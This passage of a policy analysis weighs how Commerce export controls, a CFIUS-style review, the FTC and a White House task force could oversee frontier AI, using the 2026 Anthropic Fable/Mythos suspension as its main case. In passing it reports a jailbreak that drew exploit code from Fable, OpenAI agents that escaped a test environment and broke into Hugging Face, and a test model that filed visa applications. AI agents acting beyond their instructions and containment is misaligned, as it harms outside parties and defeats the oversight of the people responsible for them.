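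2. Someone has to export it. Exporting includes sending technology abroad, and also releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. (Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.) A customer who types a question into an AI model gets an answer from a server and never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In June it took the opposite position.
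3. A licence requirement has to apply. Published rules normally list the items and destinations. Commerce can also write privately to one company, which then needs a licence as soon as the letter arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce sends these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.
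4. The company stops exporting or applies for a licence. The Departments of State, War and Energy normally review applications. A company that ignores the requirement faces criminal and civil penalties.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both uses are open to challenge. The Act provides for interim controls on technologies that several agencies have first identified together. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public-notice process (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The military-intelligence provision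 concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person.

Courts have less power over such an order than over most federal decisions because the Act exempts Commerce from the ordinary law that lets judges overturn agency decisions as arbitrary or badly explained. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

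A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly give BIS that authority, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have it. The November rule avoided the problem by controlling the export of chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule deleted the export list's entry for AI model weights. This leaves the private letter as the only method Commerce has used to restrict a frontier model.

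### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend critical software. The US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Any such approval would have been informal.

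Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

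Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos after finding "that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

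In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

#### The disputed reason

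Accounts of the reason for the order differ, partly because Lutnick gave a legal ground without the facts behind it. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported a fear that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. The two reports are compatible, since Lutnick named a danger but did not explain why these models posed it.

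Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions only minor, known vulnerabilities and leaves out the exploit code. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

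Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Commerce's account of the decision to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI.

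Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought differently on 12 June, or Anthropic may have overstated CAISI's approval. The decision may also have rested on other evidence, since Baran mentions concerns among NSA reviewers. CAISI could not publish its assessment, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

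It is also unclear who decided. Lutnick signed the letters, and Kessler said that no interagency review took place or was necessary. But Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in on the first response: Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler, the National Cyber Director and three White House aides. Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, later pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the controls ended once Anthropic had eased White House officials' concerns about the guardrails. The episode is therefore good evidence of Commerce's power but little evidence of its judgment, because Commerce may not have made the decisions.

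### Foreign-investment review as a model

Supporters of an economic-security office can make their case without defending the June letter. They could propose a process for AI like the one the Treasury already runs for foreign investment, which is more orderly.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, decides whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. Companies usually notify it voluntarily, and they have a strong reason to, because the government can review an uncleared deal years later. The Director of National Intelligence prepares a threat analysis, and the Treasury picks another agency with relevant expertise to help lead the case. The committee has 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate binding conditions, such as an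 outside monitor or limits on who sees sensitive data, and it can fine a company that breaks them. If no conditions would be enough, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

The developer of a frontier model would notify the committee before release. CAISI would supply the technical assessment, much as the intelligence agencies supply the threat analysis, and the NSA might help lead a case about cyberattacks. The committee and the developer would then have a fixed period to agree on conditions, perhaps a slower release or stronger safeguards. A developer that skipped the process could still face a later order. Kessler has already threatened something similar, telling Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if companies don't follow the voluntary path in the president's June order.

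Such a committee would have handled Fable better. Several agencies would have had to consider the case, with a named evaluator and a deadline. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and under a committee it would probably have seen more. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to give up its wind farms near a Navy site. Courts still can't review the president's final decision to block a deal.

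The comparison has limits. A purchase happens once, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks, and conditions that suited one version may not suit the next. Negotiations can also take years. The committee began examining TikTok's Chinese owner in 2019 and still had no agreement with it when Congress passed a law about the app in 2024.

The bigger difficulty is that CFIUS can act only when a foreign buyer or investor is involved. Congress would have to pass a new law before a similar committee could review an American company's release. The economic-security option would then lose its main advantage over a new agency, which is that its powers already exist.

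### Foreign access and domestic harm

An export rule restricts foreigners' access to a model but does not stop an American criminal from using it against an American hospital. In June this distinction hardly mattered, because Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. But if the company could verify nationality quickly, a similar order would leave American users with a capability the government considered too dangerous for a Canadian engineer. Allies notice the distinction too, and the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

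Export rules are also poorly suited to accidents inside a lab. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, though nobody had instructed them to. A rule about who may use the models would not have addressed this danger, which came from what the models did.

Defenders can reply that foreign governments pose the gravest risk of misuse, and that criminal law already covers domestic hackers. They can also point out that the June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A frontier lab would struggle to operate for long without such employees, so Commerce can put pressure on a company's internal work as well as its sales. This last reply is the strongest, but it only shows that Commerce has leverage over companies, not authority over domestic safety. A company could comply fully by reorganising its staff and checking its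 customers' nationality, without reducing the domestic danger.

### A company out of favour

Export-control letters are private, take effect immediately and are hard to challenge in court. This makes sense when the target is a front company buying chips for the Chinese army. But officials could also use the letters to punish an American developer they dislike, and Anthropic had reason to suspect this. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

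In April an appeals court declined to pause the designation, reasoning that judges should not manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She found the government's supporting record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

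Her ruling concerned the designation, not the export letter, so it does not prove that both had the same motive. OpenAI's treatment is the most useful comparison. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. But the government made a request of OpenAI before a full release, whereas it gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties after a full release. OpenAI complied but objected that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it.

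Defenders reply that letters to single companies are normal because risks differ between products, and that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would hardly have lifted the controls after 18 days. They can also point to Mayer Brown's suggestion that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control for every model that has them. Developers would then know which models were controlled, and uneven treatment would be easier to spot. BIS has shown little interest in this so far. When a Republican congressman asked about its policies in July, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

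### Safety as a bargaining chip

Trade offices make deals, and an official who wants something from Beijing or a large exporter may offer a weaker security rule in return. The usual example of such mixed aims is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. BIS's record on chips is a more recent one. By 11 May 2026, it had approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has linked some of these companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to the Chinese military. Not every approved sale necessarily went through, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips to China.

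The Megaspeed case is closer to what critics fear. American officials suspect the Singapore-based company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted for months to put it on the Entity List. Trump said Lutnick might have delayed to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which relays the South China Morning Post's reporting. Trump may have been wrong about Lutnick's motive, but he described a security decision that waited on diplomacy and did not present this as unusual.

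Defenders answer that every regulator bargains and that the June talks brought some safety benefits. Anthropic built a new automated filter to check requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also offered the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. CAISI could have asked for all of this, but it had no penalty to lift in return. The gain is hard to measure, however. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and if CAISI really considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the improvement may have been small.

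They can also argue that somebody has to weigh safety against growth, and that a cabinet secretary who answers to Congress is a better choice than an anonymous White House aide. That would be more persuasive if Congress could see the terms of the deal. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The five senators who wrote in August had to ask what the criteria were, which agencies applied them and how a company could appeal. A trade office would be much easier to defend if it published its conditions and CAISI's view of whether they reduced the danger, though this would probably also make it slower.

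## The case for a competition and consumer-protection authority

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), like the Commerce Department, can act under existing law, and its powers protect Americans directly, unlike export controls. It can make a company hand over documents, sue it over a false safety claim and obtain an order that binds it for years. The law it enforces covers most of the economy, except for banks, most non-profits and some others, so the FTC can act against both an AI lab and a toymaker that puts the lab's model in a doll. Its antitrust staff should also be able to spot a safety rule that would mainly keep rivals out.

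Relying on existing law has supporters in both parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in September that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Trump said the same month that the government could find wrongdoing with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", as MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports.

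### Promises about safety

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. Suppose a developer claims on its website that an outside team tested whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but no such test took place. The FTC would have to show that the company made the claim, that it was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and that it mattered to customers' decisions, but not that the model was dangerous. Proving that the claim mattered might be hardest, because few people choose a chatbot based on bioweapons tests. It would be easier if a bank had relied on a false claim about cybersecurity tests.

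The FTC has already used section 5 in this way. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The settlement bars the company from making such claims unless competent testing supports them.

A first breach of section 5 usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, but no fine. Breaking the order can then cost more than $50,000 per violation. Some orders also require companies to delete models, as the photo app Everalbum had to do in 2021 with facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

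A developer can reduce its exposure to deception cases by promising less. The Great American draft would partly fix this by requiring published safety frameworks.

The ban on unfair practices applies even to companies that made no promises. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has brought such cases over careless data security, and it could try the same argument against an AI company whose agents broke into other people's systems. But in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable security programme, because the order set no clear standard. An order to control AI agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. To write a more precise order, the FTC would need engineers who know how to contain an agent.

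### Compulsory questions

Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

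The companies have to reply fairly quickly. When the FTC asked nine firms in October 2026 how they use personal data to set prices and pay, it gave them 45 days, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. CAISI has to negotiate for information that the FTC could demand under this power. But the FTC is slower to analyze the replies. Its staff report on the 2024 partnership orders took a year, which is a long time in frontier AI.

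### The 2026 probe

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an investigation of leading AI developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names two developers and one outside evaluator, but the official described an industry-wide inquiry. The investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the incidents that are now its main focus may not have prompted it. Its legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials are looking at unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

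The FTC sent its first known demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. These were civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, rather than section 6(b) orders. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally.

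On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not say whether OpenAI was among them. The news came on the day Anthropic applied to list its shares. In its filing, the company warned investors that the probe could be expensive and force it to change the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no case against either company and no date for the testimony.

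METR's inclusion is the oddest part. Anthropic and OpenAI had both used the non-profit to analyse incidents involving their agents, so it may hold useful evidence. The FTC can demand documents from a non-profit that it probably couldn't sue under section 5. But a long demand is a heavy burden for a small organisation, and developers may share less with an evaluator if they expect its notes to reach the government's lawyers.

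### Ferguson's second job

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also one of three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, where he leads the committee on law enforcement and consumer protection. According to Curi, the task force has already told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. However, it cannot force anyone to comply.

Ferguson's committee could make these instructions more credible, since Ferguson also runs an agency that can open an investigation. The committee could also help settle who takes a case. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to sort out overlapping investigations inside the department and deal with the White House task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

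The drawback is a loss of independence from the White House. In his task force role, Ferguson reports to Trump and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Congress designed the FTC as a five-member commission with members from both parties, but Trump dismissed its Democrats and a Republican commissioner also left, so only Ferguson and one Republican colleague were still serving in April (Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence From Trump at Hearing* (2026)). The FTC had already followed the president's lead on AI in December 2025, when it cited Trump's AI plan in cancelling its order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews.

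The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, has had similar problems. Its antitrust chief, Gail Slater, lost her job after lobbyists bypassed her team to press for an end to a monopoly case against Live Nation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

None of this shows that the AI probe is political. OpenAI received its demand on the same day as Anthropic, which counts against the FTC singling out a company the administration dislikes. But Ferguson now investigates the companies while helping to write the president's policy on them. If the FTC drops the case, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evidence was weak or the White House had lost interest. State attorneys general can partly make up for FTC inaction. Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety on 14 October, under consumer-protection laws that don't depend on the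 FTC.

### Harm without a misled customer

Ferguson (2025) told Congress that the FTC's job was to be a "cop on the beat" for markets, not to make the rules. This approach works fairly well for false advertising, because the FTC can stop the advertisement and sometimes recover money for customers. But a court order is of little use after a model has helped someone release a pathogen. The FTC can ask a court to prevent a violation that is about to happen, but developers don't have to show the agency a model before release, so it would often find out too late.

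Consumer law is also poorly suited to the most serious dangers. A model that helps a terrorist plan an attack may work exactly as the company advertised. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran an internal OpenAI research model. Most of the danger therefore came from a product that no customer could buy. The FTC could still argue that careless containment was unfair to the outsiders it harmed, but that would stretch a law written for commerce.

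Ferguson's view of the incidents may narrow the inquiry further. According to Infobae, he told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That view makes it easy to hold the company responsible. But nobody had instructed OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and investigators who look only for harmful instructions may miss a model that went well beyond a harmless instruction.

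The FTC also lacks the staff to examine frontier models itself. In May 2025 Ferguson said it needed new computer systems, investigators and lawyers just to enforce a law that gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones (Mintz's *FTC Chair Ferguson Tells Congress Agency Needs Extra Resources* (2025)). Judging whether a lab contained its agents properly is much harder. The FTC could borrow experts from CAISI, but both main House texts place limits on CAISI's information, so the FTC might have to gather the same evidence again under its own powers.

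Anthropic's draft bill would limit the FTC more directly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The FTC could presumably still sue over a false safety claim, but it couldn't take the model off the market.

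### Rules that keep rivals out

Competition officials are suspicious when large companies ask for regulation, because the fixed cost of a licence or a yearly audit is hardest for smaller rivals to bear. If the leading companies also help write the standard, they can choose one they already meet.

Ferguson made this argument on 15 September, three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and an antitrust waiver. Ferguson said companies that seek both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver.

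This is a good reason to examine who bears the cost of a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is needed. A test that catches dangerous models may be worth having even if it is expensive. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as the Great American draft does. That works as long as small firms can't build models as dangerous as those of large firms.

The FTC can tell Congress how a bill would affect competition, and section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it collect the cost figures from companies. It generally can't sue companies for lobbying for rules that hurt their rivals, because antitrust law protects attempts to persuade the government. It can therefore influence regulation that entrenches incumbents mainly by advising Congress, which can ignore the advice.

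### When rivals agree to slow down

A safety agency might welcome an agreement among the leading labs to delay their next models, but the FTC or the Justice Department might have to treat it as an illegal cartel.

In his essay, Amodei first proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which any company can do alone. He then proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits. For example, if a model could break into computer systems at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies might also agree to limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.

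The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement among rivals to produce less without considering its benefits, but they weigh the good and bad effects of a limit that is part of a genuine joint project. As Holland & Knight explain, labs that fund safety research together and set their own release dates therefore face much less legal risk than labs that promise each other to slow down. A 1978 Supreme Court case suggests that a safety defence would be weak. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work, and the Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition.

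Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). Senators sought to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

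Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The agencies could build on a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and it can already review a specific plan and say whether it would sue. This would probably be enough for labs that want to warn each other about a jailbreak.

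Agency guidance would be much less useful for a slowdown. Mondaq notes that guidance governs only what the agencies choose to enforce, so private parties can still sue and, if they win an antitrust case, collect triple damages. One lawsuit already claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Companies would need an act of Congress to protect them from such suits.

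The clash exists largely because no government office can set the pace. If a regulator ordered every developer to hold back models above a certain capability until they passed a test, the companies wouldn't need an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts favoured regulation in advance for a similar reason, arguing that developers' own incentives don't protect the public. The FTC would be a poor choice to set that limit. Another contributor warned that weighing lost competition against benefits such as safety was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The FTC could usefully check that companies didn't use a slowdown to raise prices or shut out a rival, but a technical body would have to judge whether the slower pace made anyone safer.

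## The case for a White House coordinating office

The first case before the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The officials who process visas are not the ones who test AI models. Export controls would have been little help, and the FTC would have had to argue that the applications harmed consumers. Supporters of a coordinating office expect more cases like this from frontier AI and want someone close to the president to get the right departments working together.

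### Why departments might need a centre

A single model can concern half the cabinet. If it is good at finding software flaws, CISA has to protect civilian federal networks from it, the War Department has to protect its own, and the Treasury has to worry about banks. Commerce controls exports of the technology, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who misuse it. The same model might help a biologist design a vaccine or a pathogen and put junior programmers out of work, so the health and labour departments have an interest too.

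None of these departments can give orders to another. If the Treasury wants banks to have a new model early and the NSA wants to keep it secret, only the president, or someone who clearly speaks for him, can settle the matter.

The June dispute over Mythos shows the harm poor coordination can do. NSA analysts had been using the model to find weaknesses in classified American networks, but they lost access when the administration forced Anthropic to pull it back, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article in The Bulwark by one of the drafters of the 2004 intelligence reform law. A competent coordinator would have asked the NSA about its use of the model before Commerce sent its letter. But White House aides took part in the government's response from the start, so closeness to the president evidently didn't ensure that anyone asked.

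Access to the president brings speed. The task force had a charter 11 days after Trump announced it, whereas the House bill to put CAISI into law cleared its committee in June and had not passed by December. Access also gets the attention of companies, whose chief executives will come to a White House lunch at short notice. Whether it brings money is less clear. The June executive order directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws, but a president can't create new funding by order.

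The people who hold these jobs argue for combining safety with competition. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). He thinks falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries and leading would make it easier to deal with them. At his confirmation hearing, he said of AI that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it" (WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026)).

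Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, says the goal is to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly. According to MeriTalk, he wants officials to check companies' safety claims themselves rather than "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He also opposes a general slowdown because other countries would carry on.

This is close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument for weighing innovation and security together. One advantage a White House office has over the Treasury or Commerce in doing so is that it is not responsible for export licences or bond markets. But it shares the president's priorities, and Trump put leading the world in AI first in his announcement.

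### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. The model sped up AI policy work already under way at the White House, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, led the effort and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. Officials wanted more federal agencies to have Mythos so they could search their own networks for flaws, even though Trump had recently ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

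Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, helped lead the response. He sometimes clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight without burdensome rules, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The White House abandoned a signing in May, according to binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. The order Trump signed on 2 June is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. An original draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In an important concession to developers, the signed text asks for up to 30.

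The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that advanced AI requires "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies" and gives most of the work to security officials.

- Within 30 days, the War Department and the committee responsible for classified systems had to make defending their networks a priority. CISA had to issue directives to civilian agencies and make defensive AI tools easier to obtain for users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
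- In the same period, the Treasury had to set up its clearinghouse for software flaws.
- Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The same three agencies had to design the voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

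The last of these powers now gives the government a say in who gets early access to models like Mythos. A bank or software company with early access can fix flaws in its own systems before attackers find them, while its competitors may have to wait.

No official is in charge of the whole scheme, and the three lead agencies only have to consult the National Cyber Director. Yet the Wall Street Journal report credits Cairncross, the director, with implementing it. The White House ended up coordinating the work without a clear mandate in the text, which is a good argument for explicitly giving someone the job.

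The order may have changed less than the effort behind it suggests. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as largely extending existing practice to more agencies, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The order also didn't protect companies from compulsion. It disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence. That demand is legally compatible with the order, since the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Still, a developer reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have expected not to need a licence.

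### The accord of 29 September

By September the worry had shifted from what people might do with models to what AI agents had done without instructions. On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and six of them, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

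The accord fits on one page and describes four layers of checks. A company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

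None of these layers involves the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies are to meet among themselves to develop standards. The text does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

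Supporters of a White House role can fairly say that nobody else could have arranged the accord. Anthropic had won a court ruling against the administration the month before, and its chief executive still came and signed. But the president got agreement quickly partly because he asked for little. A company can choose a lenient auditor, keep the findings private and still comply with the accord's text.

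### How the task force works

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, his post did not indicate what authority the group would have or assign it a role in enforcing the accord. The charter the group adopted at its first official meeting, on 15 October, made the arrangement clearer. Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of the membership.

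| Person | Main job in October 2026 | Part in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; leads work on the accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Vice chair; law enforcement and consumer protection |
| Emil Michael | Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering | Vice chair; builds the incident-reporting system |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair |
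| JD Vance and Pete Hegseth | Vice President; Secretary of War | Members |
| David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice | Former AI czar; former Secretary of State | Outside participants |

The personnel director's agency controls much of federal hiring, and the June order had already directed it to recruit more cybersecurity specialists. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or the Treasury, the departments that issued the June letter and run the clearinghouse.

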